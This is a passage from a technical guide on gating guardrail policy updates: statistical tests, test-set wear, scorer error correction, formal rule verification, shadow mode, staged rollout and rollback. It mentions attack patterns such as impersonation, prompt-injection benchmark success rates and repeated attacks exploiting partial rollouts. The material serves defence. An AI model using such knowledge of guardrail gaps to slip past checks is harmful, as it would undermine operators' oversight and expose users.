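An operator can measure this variation by running the active policy against itself. Kaplan calls this a null test, and any difference it shows is noise. Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, an LLM-aided tutorial, proposes running an unchanged system five times and treating results within that spread as inconclusive. In its invented example, a score varies by 1.5 points on identical input. A candidate that scores less than 1.5 points below the active system gets one automatic rerun and passes if the second result is also within that range. The rule should be fixed in advance because a team with a release waiting will be tempted to rerun until the result is favourable.

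However, the band comes from five runs on the same 400 examples, so it measures how much the answers vary between runs but not how much the score would change with 400 different examples. Wang calls these prediction noise and data noise. Averaging repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, and reducing data noise requires new cases. In the 164-problem example, averaging and pairing together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

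Each case's score has to be the plain average of its runs. If a guardrail blocks a legitimate request in four runs out of ten, the case counts as 0.4 of a false block. A majority vote would count it as zero, even though two in five customers who send that request would be blocked. A vote is right only if the production system also votes. For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. It recommends reading the model's next-token probabilities where possible. This suits a classifier like Uber's, which outputs a single token, because the probability that the token is "block" replaces many repeated runs.

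An average block rate can understate the risk from repeated attacks. A guardrail that stops a particular attack nine times out of ten will let it through at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. For grave harms, an operator may therefore want to run each attack several times and count it as missed if it succeeds even once.

### Why a test set wears out

A held-out set gives a fair estimate only while the people editing the policy have learned nothing from it. Like a regression case, a held-out case loses value once an analyst has edited the policy to pass it. This also happens, more slowly, when the analyst sees only scores, because an analyst who tries many small edits and keeps those that raise the score is partly selecting edits that happen to suit those cases.

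Uber guards against this by separating its held-out cases from a discovery pool, which supplies the errors that suggest changes. Pal and colleagues keep related conversations, near-copies and all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a rule written against half of a campaign could score well by blocking the other half.

They tested each successive policy version on a separate part of the benchmark, which left roughly 670 messages per version, too few to detect small improvements reliably. The first revision's 4.2-point gain in accuracy is too large to be chance, but the second revision's 0.6-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about one point. The second revision also lowered the miss rate, but by only about eight messages, which could be chance too. Running both the second and third versions on the last part would have given a stronger comparison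 without using more data, since neither version had been tuned on it.

The simplest remedy is a fresh sample for each release. For benign traffic, this mainly takes labelling time. New attacks are harder to get, because somebody has to invent them or collect them from real incidents. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a release-testing system that calculates how many cases a gate needs and raises an alarm when a test set has been used too many times. Its developers found that even experienced engineers at large technology companies could be unsure how large a test set should be. A retired set can still be added to the discovery pool.

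Another remedy is for the gate to return only yes or no. Ten releases can then produce 1,024 different sequences of results, so there are at most about a thousand different candidates that an analyst with a fixed way of working might submit. To keep the 5% guarantee for all of them, the gate must test each at a level of 5%/1,024. This raises the clean run needed for a 1% limit from 300 cases to about 990, a modest increase for ten releases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) builds a general method on yes-or-no results.

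The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), allows numerical answers. When the analyst asks for a score, the Thresholdout algorithm computes it on both the data the analyst can see and the hidden holdout. If the two scores are close, it returns the one from the visible data, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

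For a guardrail with tight limits, the noise is a serious drawback. At a false-block rate of 1%, a holdout of 2,000 cases has a standard error of 0.2 points even before the algorithm adds noise, so a margin of 0.2 points could not be distinguished from sampling error. Both methods also hide the failed cases, which a human reviewer often needs to see. A reviewer who notices that all 12 false blocks are check-in forms has found a real fault, but those 12 cases and others like them can no longer count as unseen test data for the next version.

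Repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely, even when each attempt is tested on fresh cases. If an analyst submits ten candidates that are exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing on a new sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The approval record should therefore include failed attempts, so that a reviewer can see how many came before the pass.

### Errors in labels and automatic scorers

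A guardrail's decision is easy to record, but checking whether it was right requires a correct label. If 1% of the cases in a benign workload are mislabeled attacks, a perfect guardrail will have a measured false-block rate of 1%, and the test can't show that it meets a 1% limit. In tests of a whole system, a language model usually decides whether each answer was harmful, and it sometimes marks harmless answers as harmful and harmful ones as harmless.

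If the scorer's error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models. Let *r* be the share of answers that the scorer flags as harmful, *t* the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The corrected rate is

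true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For example, suppose a scorer flags 80 of 1,000 answers to attacks, or 8%. Earlier human checks found that it flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 3.5%, so more than half of the apparent attack successes were probably scorer mistakes.

The precision of the corrected figure depends on how many answers people checked. If they measured the two error rates on 100 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 7%. A million more scored answers would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample of harmless answers. With 2,000 harmless answers, the interval would be about 1.4% to 6%.

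*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. It converts the limit on the true rate of harmful answers into a limit on the rate the scorer flags, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in the scorer's error rates. In the example, a 5% limit on harmful answers becomes a 9.25% limit on flagged answers. With 1,000 scored answers and the smaller set of human checks, the system passes only if the scorer flags less than about 6.4%. If the scorer's error rates were known exactly, the limit would be 7.7%. The system fails either way, although its corrected rate of 3.5% is below the 5% limit. The paper also finds that when a scorer is poor enough, the small human-labelled set gives a better test on its own.

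Current scorers make enough errors to matter. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared its scorer with human labels on 859 responses. It reports a false non-violating rate of 16.4%, which measures harmful responses that the scorer passes as acceptable, and also reports that language-model judges generally tend to call safe responses unsafe. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but only one reviewer labelled each of the rest. The human-labelled set also had no examples of two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. A scorer can be accurate on role-play but poor on ciphers, so an operator would ideally check it separately for each attack family.

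Scoring the candidate and the active policy with the same scorer removes some of the error, because a constant bias affects both. In the example, a true rise of one point would appear as 0.85 points. Kaplan makes this argument for measuring change rather than absolute levels, except when the change falls entirely within the scorer's blind spots. An example would be a new kind of attack that the scorer doesn't recognise as harmful.

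The choice of scorer and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for this variation. Adding test cases makes this understatement worse, because the calculated interval narrows around a figure that would have been different with another reasonable scorer. Scoring a sample of answers with a second model, and with differently worded instructions, shows how much of a candidate's apparent improvement depends on the scorer.

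## Can policy updates be checked by proof as well as by samples?

A sampled test covers only the requests in the sample. If a policy consists of formal rules over defined fields, software can also check an update against every request those fields can describe. The operator still has to check separately whether the fields are filled in correctly and whether the rules express the intended policy.

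### Which policies allow proof

A proof needs rules whose conditions are either true or false for any given request. "Refunds above $50 require approval" qualifies because a refund's amount and approval status can be recorded as fields. "Refuse anything unsafe" doesn't qualify unless someone defines "unsafe". Uber's plain-language intents and Sangfor's trained classifier don't qualify either, because what they cover depends on a model's output.

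*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that 85% state no requirements precise enough to verify. In three of the others, formal rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with a simple check. The benchmarks with verifiable requirements all concern agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, so proof probably suits a booking assistant much better than a general chatbot.

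### Two rules and a counterexample

Suppose the travel company writes its e-mail rules over three fields: the document (itinerary, invoice, ticket or passport scan), the address (on the account, typed in the chat, or other) and the requester (account holder, someone else, or unknown). Two of its rules are:

- Rule 1: refuse if the requester is someone else.
- Rule 2: allow if the document is an itinerary and the address was typed in the chat.

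The company asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, for a request that meets the conditions of both rules. The solver returns a counterexample:

document = itinerary, address = typed in the chat, requester = someone else

This describes the attacker posing as a traveller's secretary, whom version 15 of the company's policy often let through. If the company adds "and the requester is the account holder" to Rule 2, the solver reports that no request meets both conditions. This example has only three fields, so a person could check all 36 combinations by hand. Twenty fields with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations, but a solver can often give an answer because it works from the conditions and doesn't have to try every combination.

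A solver can also compare two versions of a policy by looking for a request that the candidate allows and the active policy refuses. If there is none, the candidate can't add misses, so the operator can skip the attack test and run only the over-refusal test. The reverse search shows whether the candidate can add false blocks.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to control an agent's permissions while it works. A language model proposes changes to the permitted tool calls as the agent learns more about its task. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while changes that expand them need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, only 6% of updates needed approval. A release gate could sort policy edits the same way, so that reviewers spend most of their time on edits that allow something new.

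### How VEPA checks an update

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that revises its own formal rules after feedback on its decisions. A language model, the parser, first turns each agent action into a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part has fields with fixed lists of values, such as "public" or "confidential" for the data's sensitivity. The parser enters "unknown" when it can't determine a value.

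Each rule combines a condition on these fields with a decision, such as refusing to send confidential data to an external recipient. If no active rule applies, the policy gives no decision, and the operator needs a fallback, such as a language model, to make one.

Two rules *r* and *r′* conflict if they make opposite decisions about at least one possible event:

*d*<sub>r</sub> ≠ *d*<sub>r′</sub> and Scope(*r*) ∩ Scope(*r′*) ≠ ∅

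Here *d* is a rule's decision, and the rule's scope is the set of events that meet its condition. The travel company's two rules conflicted in this sense before the correction.

A regression has its usual meaning, written here for an event *e* with correct decision *y*:

*G*<sub>old</sub>(*e*) = *y* but *G*<sub>new</sub>(*e*) ≠ *y*

*G* is the policy's decision. Abstaining on an event that the old policy decided correctly also counts as a regression.

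VEPA searches for conflicts among all the events that the fields can describe, so finding none proves there are none among those events. It checks for regressions only on stored examples with known answers, as an operator does with regression cases, so that check is still a sampled test. The regression check does take few resources and is repeatable, because formal rules always give the same decision on the same record.

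After each round of feedback, VEPA uses a language model to propose up to 30 patches that add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A verifier rejects any patch that uses an undefined field or value, or that creates a conflict, and returns the conflicting rules to the model. Each remaining patch gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for repairing past failures and one for preserving correct decisions. VEPA ranks the patches by the lower of their two scores and chooses the one that ranks highest.

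This procedure can favour a candidate with more regressions. For example, a candidate that scores 0.80 on repair and 0.90 on preservation beats one that scores 0.70 and 0.99. An operator who wants a firm limit on regressions would have to add one.

A verified rule takes effect only after it has agreed with enough labelled cases. It needs 13 cases if it has never been wrong, about 32 if it has been wrong once and about 51 if it has been wrong twice. At these thresholds, the median estimate of the rule's error rate is at most 5%. This requirement is lenient, because after 13 cases without an error, the same calculation gives a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases without an error. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lenient setting so that rules could take effect with little feedback. They also warn that some of these cases may have helped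 shape the rule, which would make its record look better than it would on new cases.

### What VEPA's experiments found

The experiments used 3,293 recorded agent interactions from three benchmarks. In each round, the guardrail judged new cases, received the correct answers for half of them, and updated its rules. The table shows results after ten rounds on all three benchmarks combined. AGrail and LiSA store lessons in ordinary language for a model to read, while RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree are older methods for learning rules from data. The F1 score here is the average of separate scores for allowing and refusing.

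| Method | Final F1 | Previously correct decisions that became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA did best on both measures. The verifier accounted for much of this. Accepting the language model's patches unchecked lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. When the researchers reversed 10% of the feedback labels, VEPA still led with an F1 of 0.81, against 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA.

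The F1 scores in the table cover only events to which VEPA's active rules applied. When the researchers ran the benchmarks separately, the rules covered between 80% and 89% of events by the last round. An F1 of 0.86 with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases means that about one decision in seven was wrong, even though the rules never contradicted each other. Like Sangfor's F1, VEPA's doesn't separate false blocks from misses.

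### Floors and ceilings in AutoCedar

Requiring that a policy have no conflicts is a weak test, because a policy that refuses everything passes it. A stronger proof needs a formal statement of what the policy must allow and refuse.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, produce such statements for access-control policies, which determine what each user of a piece of software may do. Their system, AutoCedar, writes policies in Cedar, a formal language for such rules. It first defines a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most that it may allow. The finished policy has to lie between them:

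floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

Refusing a request in the floor is a false block, and allowing one outside the ceiling is a miss. The policy may allow or refuse requests between the floor and the ceiling. Over-refusal and attack tests check samples for false blocks and misses, while a solver can check every request that the fields describe.

A floor for the travel company could include every customer who enters a passport number in their own check-in form. Version 17's ban on sending passport numbers would then have failed immediately, with a check-in form as the counterexample. But whoever wrote the floor would have had to think of check-in forms, whereas the sampled test found the problem without anyone anticipating it.

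Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. A language model translates each requirement into a short formal condition, and a person or another model approves or rejects the condition. AutoCedar then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions and fixes them before a model writes the policy.

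The repair loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a candidate policy.
2. Software checks that the candidate is valid Cedar, and a solver compares it with each floor and ceiling.
3. If the candidate breaks a ceiling, the model receives the instruction "tighten". If it refuses something in a floor, the instruction is "loosen". The model also receives any counterexample.
4. The model tries again, up to 20 times by default. It can't change the floors or ceilings, and if no candidate passes, AutoCedar returns no policy.

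When the researchers removed the embargo rule from a finished album policy, the solver returned a request by the producer to download an embargoed track. In a run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first candidate policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. The model was told to loosen the policy, and its second candidate passed all 79 checks.

### When a proved policy is still wrong

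When given target floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 benchmark tasks, averaging 1.67 attempts with GPT-5.5 and 2.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94 with the solver's ordinary feedback and on all 100 with AutoCedar's fuller repair instructions.

A second experiment tested whether AutoCedar could also set the right floors and ceilings. The researchers gave it 200 written requirements for which they had independently built correct policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check against their own floors and ceilings but were still wrong, because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16 of the 19, only the floor was wrong, because it included requests that the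 correct policy refuses.

About one in ten of the policies that passed every check was wrong, usually because it allowed too much. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a policy matches an organisation's intent only as far as its approved plan does. For example, if the fields record only that a user is a "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The reviewer has to catch this mistake because no later check will reveal it, and the researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

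The approach is still useful for updates, because AutoCedar links each condition to the sentence it came from. If a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only this album's producer, one of the four conditions goes back for approval and the other three stay approved. The new policy then has to satisfy the whole revised target, so a correction to one rule can't silently break another rule the target covers.

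### What still needs samples

A formally sound rule can still block nearly all the legitimate tool calls it governs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies for airline and retail agents into formal rules. The model turned an instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that also blocked the lookups needed to authenticate them. Simple checks against the tools' definitions repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. During development, however, one structurally sound rule refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks the agent had completed successfully. They found this by replaying recorded conversations, which is a sampled over-refusal test.

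Proving that software enforces a policy correctly doesn't remove the need to test the policy on legitimate tasks. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove that their guardrail allows a tool call only when the formal policy permits it. They tested it with a fixed policy that let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A candidate policy could pass the same kind of proof and still prevent agents from completing most legitimate tasks.

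The parser needs its own sampled test, because VEPA's guarantees apply only after the parser fills in the fields. If it labels 2% of external recipients as internal, a rule against sending confidential data to external recipients will miss those cases, even if the operator has checked the rule carefully. Attackers can also write text to mislead the parser. To test it, an operator can have people fill in the fields for a sample of raw events and count the parser's mistakes in each field. Editing a rule doesn't change the parser, so the operator can reuse the results for several updates. The operator needs to review them again if an update relies on a field that no earlier rule used, because mistakes in that field didn't matter before.

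Missing information can also make a rule allow too much. In VEPA, a rule that allows an action when the recipient is "not external" also applies when the recipient is unknown, unless the rule explicitly excludes "unknown". A solver can find this mistake if the operator asks whether the policy allows any event with an unknown recipient. Where possible, taking a field directly from the tool call or the company's database is safer because it avoids the parser.

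A proof can't cover anything the fields don't record. The travel company's three fields describe one e-mail at a time, so they can't express a rule against sending 40 customers' itineraries to the same address. Red-teamers or staff reviewing real traffic might notice such an attack. The company would then need to add a field that counts earlier messages to each address, write a rule that uses it, and test both.

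## What happens between passing the tests and full enforcement?

A candidate policy that passes its tests has not yet handled live requests. Operators can introduce it in stages, so that a fault the tests missed affects few users before someone notices it. At Uber, a person first reviews the frozen candidate. Uber then runs it in shadow mode, enforces it for a limited share of traffic, and makes it the active policy. Uber keeps the previous version ready to restore if needed.

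### The frozen snapshot

A snapshot is a frozen copy of a policy that later edits cannot change. Without one, an analyst could reword a rule after the tests, and an untested version could go live. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber prevents this. Analysts edit a working copy of an agent's four lists of intents, which Uber then copies into a snapshot for deployment. To change a policy that is already in shadow mode or in force, analysts clone the working copy, edit the clone, and put it through testing and review as a new candidate.

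Freezing a policy ensures that the results from one stage apply to the version in the next, though it doesn't reveal any faults. But a snapshot fixes only what it contains. Uber's agents share a classifier and a central list of attack patterns, so a change to either could alter what a guardrail blocks even if its own four lists stay the same. An operator can record the versions of these shared parts with the snapshot and retest when one changes. The operator can also read the policy back after loading it, and should stop the release if this copy differs from the one that passed.

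### Human review

Reviewers can easily miss the effect of an edit if they see only its wording. Version 15 of the travel company's policy changed one rule about itineraries in a way that looked harmless. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a "decision diff", which lists the cases that a candidate policy newly allows, newly blocks or newly sends to a person. For version 15, the list would have included the secretary attacks that the edit newly let through. At Cisco, threat analysts and the owners of the machine-learning models review similar differences between guardrail versions.

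The reviewer can stop the release by withholding approval. But a review can't reveal a fault that none of the cases trigger, and it may be hurried. A firewall rule that had passed review caused an outage in July 2019 at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in 60 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019).

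### Shadow mode

An operator can run the candidate policy on real requests without enforcing its decisions to see how it handles subjects and phrasings missing from the test collection. Uber runs each candidate on a sample of its traffic and looks for disagreements with the active policy.

Suppose the travel company runs version 16 alongside version 14 on 200,000 requests. Version 16 would allow 3,100 requests that version 14 blocks, and block 100 that version 14 allows. To judge which version is right, the staff read all 100 newly blocked requests and a random 200 of the newly allowed ones. They find that 90 of the new blocks are mistakes and that one of the 200 newly allowed requests is an attack. Version 16 therefore adds 90 false blocks but removes about 3,000. One attack in 200 suggests about 15 among the 3,100, but the 95% interval runs from less than one to about 85, so the staff should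 read more of these requests before relying on that estimate. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

Shadow mode also can't show how people will react to the candidate's decisions, because nobody outside the company sees them. When version 14 blocks a request, the assistant never writes an answer, so shadow mode can't test version 16's rules for answers on the requests that a looser policy would newly allow. If version 14 allows a request that version 16 would have blocked, the conversation continues, and shadow mode then tests version 16 on messages that the customer might never have sent. Attackers see only the active policy's refusals, so they can't yet look for ways around the new one.

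The release stops if people confirm more new errors than the operator's limits allow, or if the candidate runs too slowly. Running the candidate in shadow can also slow the active policy if they share hardware. On the single accelerator that Uber tested, the slowest 1% of guardrail calls took more than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 calls a second. If that accelerator handled 20 calls a second for the active policy, running a candidate on all of that traffic would raise the load to 40. The operator can avoid this by running the candidate on only a sample of the traffic or giving it its own hardware.

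### A non-blocking rule that took Cloudflare offline

On July 2, 2019, a firewall rule that wasn't blocking anything caused a global outage at Cloudflare. The rule targeted cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. Cloudflare deployed it in "simulate" mode, its version of shadow mode, to measure false positives and false negatives on real traffic. The rule still had to run on that traffic, and it contained a regular expression that could match the same text in an enormous number of ways. Checking them exhausted the processors that handled web traffic worldwide. The outage lasted 27 minutes and at one point cut Cloudflare's traffic by 80%.

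Graham-Cumming uses a simplified version of the expression to show how the work grows. Matching it against "x=x" takes 23 steps, but with 20 x's after the equals sign it takes 555.

Before deployment, the rules passed Cloudflare's tests on a huge collection of requests, some that the firewall should block and some that it should allow. But the tests didn't measure processor use, and engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier.

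Cloudflare's procedure allowed a routine rule change to go everywhere at once, which took a few seconds. Other software went first to a location that only employees used, then to a small group of non-paying customers, and then to three locations with both paying and non-paying customers.

Cloudflare restored the missing protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules. It also planned to add performance measurements to its tests and switch to a regular-expression engine with guaranteed limits on running time. It would release new rules in stages, except in emergencies when attackers were already active.

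Pattern rules in an AI guardrail can fail in the same way. Plain-language policies carry a milder risk, which is that longer policies take a classifier more time to process. For both kinds, the gate needs limits on running time and memory as well as on the two error rates, and the test cases should include very long and awkward inputs.

### Enforcement for a small share of traffic

Enforcing a candidate for 1% of customers lets an operator see for the first time how people respond to it. Customers may complain about new blocks, rephrase their requests or give up, and attackers may discover that an old trick now works.

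A small rollout is much better at revealing false blocks than misses. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 1,000 attacks, and the candidate policy handles 1% of this traffic. If the candidate doubles the false-block rate from 0.5% to 1%, false blocks in the trial rise from about 50 a day to about 100, and some of the affected customers will complain. If it doubles the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the trial lets through one attack a day instead of one every two days, and the attackers won't report it.

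The operator should assign whole accounts to the trial rather than individual requests. If it chose 5% of requests at random, an attacker who repeated the same attack 50 times would have about a 92% chance of reaching the new policy at least once. If it chose 5% of accounts, an attacker with one account would have a 5% chance. Assigning accounts also keeps the rules from changing mid-conversation.

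The first customers to receive an update may not resemble the rest. In December 2025, Cloudflare raised the amount of each request that its firewall inspects to 1 MB. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change for paid plans after false positives rose, but kept it for free plans, which had no such increase. Cloudflare usually releases software to free users first, and it would have missed the problem if it had looked only at them.

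### CrowdStrike's update without stages

CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, released a faulty update on July 19, 2024, without a limited rollout. The update contained new patterns for detecting attacks, which serve a similar purpose to new guardrail rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the definition for this type of pattern, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. The Content Validator, a program that checked the update against the definition, passed it because the program was built to expect 21 values. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

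CrowdStrike's earlier tests and four earlier updates of the same type had used a wildcard in the 21st field, so they worked without the software needing a value for it. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists trust in the validator and those earlier successes among the grounds for releasing the July update, but neither was a test of the new update on the software that would run it.

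CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now use specific values in every field, and it tests every new update instead of relying on tests of the general type. It also hired two outside companies to review the code. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) confirms that updates now go through deployment rings, which are progressively larger groups of machines. CrowdStrike collects data after each ring before continuing, and it can roll back an update if it finds crashes, a jump in false positives or slower performance. Customers have more control over where and when they receive updates.

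Even a small first ring would probably have exposed the July fault, because affected machines crashed as soon as Windows sent the next relevant event. But a guardrail policy that stops catching a rare attack could pass through every ring unnoticed.

### Cisco's two release routes

Cisco uses a quick route for text-pattern rules and a slower one for classifiers, so it can respond to a new attack with a pattern rule while it retrains a classifier. Swanda and colleagues divide the quick route into three environments. In the first, Cisco compares the old and new rules on stored prompts. In the second, it runs the complete guardrail, including the new rules, on a large collection of prompts. In the third, it releases the rules gradually to customers, with the option of using shadow mode. Each environment has its own criteria, and the release stops if the rules don't meet them.

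Shadow mode is a standard step for a new classifier or new code for combining the guardrail's outputs. Cisco first compares the new guardrail with the current one on a selected set of prompts. If the tests reveal systematic errors, staff can correct them by updating the pattern rules. The guardrail that enters shadow mode may then differ from the one tested, so an operator using this method should rerun the tests with the updated rules in place. Cisco decides whether to proceed based on changes in the false-positive rate, recall, and the share of prompts flagged. When customers' actual prompts aren't available, it checks for a rise in flags on synthetic or previously captured prompts. It then moves customers to the new version gradually.

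Cisco never edits a deployed guardrail version. It installs the new version beside the old one, and a central program sends each customer's requests to the right version. Cisco can roll back by sending those requests to the old version again. This arrangement also lets engineers release other repairs without waiting for the lengthy checks on a new classifier. Swanda and colleagues describe the design but give no error rates or rollback counts for the platform, so it's unclear how often it stops a bad release.

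### Full enforcement and Uber's production rates

Some faults are too rare to appear in a limited rollout. If one request in 100,000 triggers a fault, a service with a million requests a day will see it about once every ten days in a 1% trial, and about ten times a day under full enforcement. Operators therefore need to keep monitoring after the rollout ends. Uber records each decision with the policy version and the response time, which helps staff trace a sudden change to a particular release.

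By Uber's own figures, its production rates are below 1% for false blocks and below 2% for misses, but Pal and colleagues give no sample size or time period. Both rates are lower than the 3.6% and 4.7% that the revised list of allowed intents achieved on PAGE. The difference is plausible because everyday traffic probably contains fewer difficult cases than a benchmark designed to include them.

The miss rate is harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the guardrail misses at most 2% of the cases it should block, Uber would need at least 149 independent cases of this kind and no misses. If only one request in 1,000 were such a case, Uber would need a random sample of about 149,000 requests to find that many. Uber can collect them more easily from agents that must also block off-topic questions, but a low miss rate on those questions may be weak evidence of how well the guardrail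 blocks deliberate attacks. The production rates also come from policies already in force, so they don't show how many bad candidates the earlier stages stopped.

### Rolling back

Rollback replaces a faulty policy with the last one that worked, but someone first has to find the fault and reach the controls. During Cloudflare's 2019 outage, the first alarm came three minutes after a faulty firewall rule went out. Staff identified the firewall as the cause 15 minutes later, then needed another seven minutes to switch it off, partly because their login system depended on the failed network. The plan for rolling back the rule required two complete builds of the firewall, which took too long. Cloudflare ran without the firewall for 45 minutes while staff confirmed the cause and tested a fix.

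Switching off an AI guardrail would restore service but let every attack reach the main model. Restoring a saved snapshot of the policy avoids this if the fault is in the policy and not in the software that runs it.

Switching something off can also cause a failure. In December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually increasing its firewall's inspection limit when staff noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They disabled the tool, a supposedly harmless change, through a system that updates the whole network within seconds instead of in stages. Nobody had disabled that type of rule this way before, and doing so triggered a bug that had existed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers with about 28% of its web traffic.

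Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now rolls out most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. If the software can't use a new configuration, it keeps using the last working one if possible. Otherwise, each product either lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, whichever is less harmful. A guardrail operator faces the same choice. For example, the travel assistant could answer questions about baggage limits without its guardrail but stop sending e-mails until the guardrail works again.

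Rolling back to the old policy can't undo an attack that the new one already missed, and it reopens any gap that the new one closed. That policy may also predate a new feature, such as car hire at the travel company, and block everyone who tries to use it.

### Testing before release or reversing afterwards

An operator that can roll back quickly might skip the gate and simply reverse any update that causes trouble. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared gating updates with reversing them afterwards on a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg in a hole. In each of four runs, they damaged three updates by adding random noise to the parameters of the robot's control software. They measured performance by reward, a score for progress on the task.

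The gate tested each update and the current version on 30 new attempts, and accepted the update if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback rule accepted every update, then restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Method | Damaged updates stopped or reversed | Undamaged updates rejected or reversed | Average loss of reward after damage |
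| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 0 of 12 | None | 14.5% |
| Gate before release | 12 of 12 | 22.5% | None |
| Accept everything, then roll back | 9 of 12 | None | 17.6% |

The gate's perfect result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen damage large enough to exceed its 10% limit. The share of undamaged updates it rejected is more informative, at 0% in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse.

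The rollback rule never fired without cause, but it missed all three damaged updates in one run. These updates reduced reward by between 6% and 13.4%, less than the 15% drop that the rule allowed. When the rule fired, the robot had already performed badly for a round. Performance usually recovered within about one round even without rollback, because the robot kept training.

The case for testing before release also applies to guardrails, because a rollback rule can act only after a fault has affected live use. The experiment's percentages can't be applied to guardrails, since they come from four simulated runs with random damage, whereas a policy edit may affect only one kind of request. A faulty policy also won't repair itself through further training. The fault is likely to be harder to detect too, because live requests arrive without labels, whereas the robot received a reward for every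 attempt.

Qin and colleagues also tested a safety filter that they had judged only by how many violations of safety limits it prevented. On five of six tasks, it prevented 98% to 100% of violations, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. The robot completed none of the six tasks with the filter on, but without it the robot had succeeded on only one, 2% of the time. During a rollout, an operator therefore needs to track completed legitimate tasks as well as missed attacks.

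## How does hashing make the approval record tamper-evident?

After an attack gets past a guardrail, customers or investigators may ask what the operator tested before releasing the policy, which the approval record should show. But the operator usually keeps that record, and after an incident it has a motive to alter the record to make the testing look more thorough. Hashing makes such a change detectable, provided that someone the operator doesn't control holds a digest of the original.

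### What the record must identify

The record has to identify everything that could have changed the result. It needs a digest beside each file name to identify the file's exact contents, because anyone with access can overwrite a file called "attacks-v3" and keep its name.

| Item | What the record should hold |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | Digest of the snapshot |
| Rest of the guardrail | Versions of the classifier, its thresholds and any shared lists, and of the main model if the guardrail is a probe |
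| Test sets | Digest of each pool, including its labels |
| Scoring code | Digest of the code, with the version and instructions of any model that judges answers |
| Limits | The limits and margins, and when the operator set them |
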